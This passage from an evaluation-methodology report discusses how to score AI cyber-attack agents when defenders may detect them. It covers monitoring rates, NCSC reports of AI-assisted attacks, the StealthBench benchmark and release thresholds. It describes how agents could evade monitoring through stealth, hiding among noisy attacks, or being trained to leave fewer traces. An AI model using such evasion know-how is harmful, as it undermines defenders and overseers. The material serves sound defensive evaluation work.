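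If a fifth of organisations have full monitoring and the rest have none, model A's average chance of success within ten attempts is 0.87 and model B's is 0.78, so A is still more dangerous despite being noisier. B overtakes A only when about 43% of organisations are monitored. An attacker who doesn't need to breach any particular organisation can do better than these averages by concentrating on the unmonitored ones.

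Another objection is that some attackers don't fear getting caught. This is a good reason to set *L* to zero for a criminal gang beyond the reach of the police. But detection can still prevent campaign success, because the attacker fails if the defender removes it from the network and it can't get back in.

A more serious problem is that fast agents may finish before anyone responds. Automatic responses would help, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. As Martin reports it, an attacker knows when an exploit has worked, but a defender often has no clear sign of success. A bad defensive action can also do as much damage as the attack, for instance by blocking something the business depends on. Chismon concludes that for now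 a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

Evaluators should therefore limit what the automated defender on a range may do, or *d* will be too high. The NCSC suggests judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one employee's laptop would usually be acceptable, but not closing every firewall, as the AI defenders did on Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' 30-machine network.

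The best field evidence comes from another post, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In September, Britain had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. In this November post, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since then, affecting several sectors. The attackers used programs, originally built for authorised security tests, that run hacking agents automatically. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, Artex, to break into the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

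According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC considers these programs faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, but also noisy and easy to detect. This supports a discount, at least for the agents that criminals use now. But some of the attacks succeeded despite the noise. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a passage of the post saying that some services went down and that attackers compromised some systems and gained a foothold without exploiting any new weaknesses.

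Organisations can report only the attacks they notice, so a quiet agent would rarely appear in the NCSC's evidence or Mandiant's figures. The NCSC warns that detection may get harder if future programs "prioritise stealth".

A large number of noisy attacks can also hide a quieter one. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Whitehouse warned that organisations could be overwhelmed by this activity, which he called the "new normal". In the triage example, the team had a 64% chance of examining at least one of an attack's ten alerts. If other agents added 2,000 alerts that day, the chance would fall to about 29%. A range with one attacker at a time doesn't include these extra alerts, so its *d* will be too high for a company under constant attack.

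On this evidence, a discount makes sense for an organisation that has measured how often its own team detects and stops attacks. It is much harder to justify for a whole country, because nobody knows how many organisations could match the defender in the test.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing a score gives both sides a reason to change their behaviour. Attackers can switch to the model that defenders found hardest to catch, so an average over several models would understate the danger. Defenders can write rules to detect the behaviour that exposed an agent, which makes the old score too high until attackers adjust. Defenders may also monitor less. If a company halved its monitoring after reading that A succeeds only 46% of the time, A's chance of success would rise to 63%.

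Developers could use a stealth score as a training target. Dawson and Wood suspect that agents are careless because their training rewards successful exploits without penalising the traces they leave, though they didn't test this. If they are right, penalising traces might make agents much less careless. StealthBench provides most of what a developer needs for this, including the tasks, an automatic check for success and the judges' verdicts. Dawson and Wood released it to support the development of "stealth-aware agents" as well as better monitoring. A firm that does authorised testing has good reason to want an agent that doesn't leak passwords or delete data, but a criminal could also use an agent trained to leave fewer traces.

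The public ranking seems less dangerous than the tasks. The attackers in the NCSC's cases already use cheap open models, and GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, scored within four percentage points of the top model on StealthBench. A capable attacker can also test models privately against detection software. Rankings based on real alerts, which StealthBench doesn't use, would be more useful to attackers, but also to defenders.

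The most sensitive data are detection rates for each type of action, because a list of actions that raised no alert could help an intruder avoid detection. Defenders need the same list to improve their monitoring. An evaluator can publish overall scores and ranges, but give the action-level results and run records only to security companies and agencies such as the NCSC. Keeping some tasks secret also makes it harder to train a model on the test. Since outsiders can't check a score without the records, at least one independent evaluator should have access to them.

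### Applying the score to a release rule

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold shows how such a score might affect a decision about a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only "High". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

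For the criterion about finding and exploiting unknown flaws, an evaluator should use pass@k, because attackers can do most of that work privately. The criterion about new kinds of attack is harder to apply, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether "hardened targets" have a security team. Solving AISI's Zero Energy, which had no such team, is strong evidence that a model meets this criterion if "hardened" means well secured, but doesn't settle whether it does if "hardened" also means closely monitored.

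To rule out a danger, an evaluator should use the lowest *d* that the data allow, not the best estimate. With 6 detections in 12 failures, this would raise A's estimated success in long campaigns from 0.46 to 0.63. With no detections in 12 failures, the lowest possible *d* is zero, so B's estimated success would not be discounted.

A developer should probably apply the threshold to the unpenalised score, because detection depends on the defender as well as the model. If the threshold applied to the penalised score, a model just below it could cross it when companies cut their monitoring, even though the model hadn't changed. Using the unpenalised score will sometimes restrict a model that poses little danger to well-monitored companies, which is a drawback when those companies want to use it for defence. The developer can reduce this problem by using the penalised score to identify which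 organisations can handle a wider release and which need a warning first.

### What a report should contain

The table below lists what an evaluator should report, with entries for the two hypothetical models. In this example, the defender caught A in 10 of 20 failures and B in 1 of 20. The 95% ranges in brackets are calculated as if the success rates per attempt, 30% and 15%, were known, so the true uncertainty is larger. The ranges for campaign success overlap even without this added uncertainty, so the evaluator should describe the ranking as unsettled.

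| Item | Entry for models A and B |
|---|---|
| Unpenalised score | pass@10: A 0.97, B 0.80 |
| Penalised score | Campaign success within ten attempts: A 0.46 (0.37–0.61), B 0.69 (0.41–0.80) |
| Defender | One fixed version of an AI defender, allowed to isolate single machines, with a response within an hour |
| Instructions | Agents knew about the monitoring and could stop at any time |
| Excluded runs | Number of refusals, cheating cases and technical faults |
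| Monitoring effort, *q* | 1 in the test, with scores also calculated for 0, 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Detection chance, *d* | A 0.50 (0.27–0.73), B 0.05 (0.001–0.25) |
| Loss relative to gain, *L*/*G* | An attack is worth starting below 0.86 with A (0.59–1.6) and below 3.5 with B (0.71 to over 100) |
| When B is more dangerous | Within ten attempts, if the defender inspects more than about a quarter of them |
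| When A is more dangerous | With four attempts or fewer, if the attacker regains access after more than three quarters of responses, or if fewer than about 43% of targets have monitoring |
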